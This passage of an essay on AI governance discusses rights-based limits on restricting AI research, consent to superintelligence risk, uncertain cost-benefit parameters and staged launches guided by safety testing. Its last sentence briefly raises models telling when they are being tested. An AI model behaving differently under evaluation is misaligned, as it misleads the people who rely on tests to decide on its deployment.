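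The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights offers a compromise. In a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, it lets governments restrict free expression and movement as far as the situation strictly requires, but it never lets them torture people, enslave them, or punish them for something that was legal when they did it. A government could apply the same approach to AI by ruling out some measures completely and choosing among the rest by weighing their expected harms and benefits. It might then limit publication of some training methods for a few years, but it couldn't imprison a researcher for having published one before the ban.

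Rights also count against the companies. Bostrom's heart patient consents to an operation that risks only the patient's own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everybody's life without their consent. If Anyone Builds It's *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* says that, as far as its authors know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. For people who want to escape death, the page recommends brain preservation, which is also a long shot but endangers nobody else, arguing that it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence.

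### Numbers that nobody knows

Every term in the rule is a guess, and the guesses are correlated. People who think governments are incompetent will expect a halt to prevent little and do a lot of damage, so they will choose a low *a* and a high *t*. People who distrust AI companies will choose a high *a* and a low *t*. With *a* anywhere from 1 to 10 and *t* anywhere from −1 to 8, correct arithmetic can lead to either conclusion.

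The problem gets worse if trillions of future people count fully. A tiny reduction in extinction risk seems to outweigh any loss of liberty today, but a tiny increase in t, the probability of permanent tyranny, matters just as much, because tyranny would harm those trillions too. The answer depends on differences in probability that are far too small for anyone to estimate.

Governments can reduce their dependence on these guesses by deciding in stages. In one version of Bostrom's model, nobody knows at first how dangerous a new system is, but researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The tests can usually distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, launching sooner after good results and later after bad ones does better than launching on any date chosen in advance.

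A restriction could work the same way, with limits that tighten after a serious incident and expire if the evidence improves. This only helps if officials are willing to act on test results they dislike, and if models can't tell when they are being tested.
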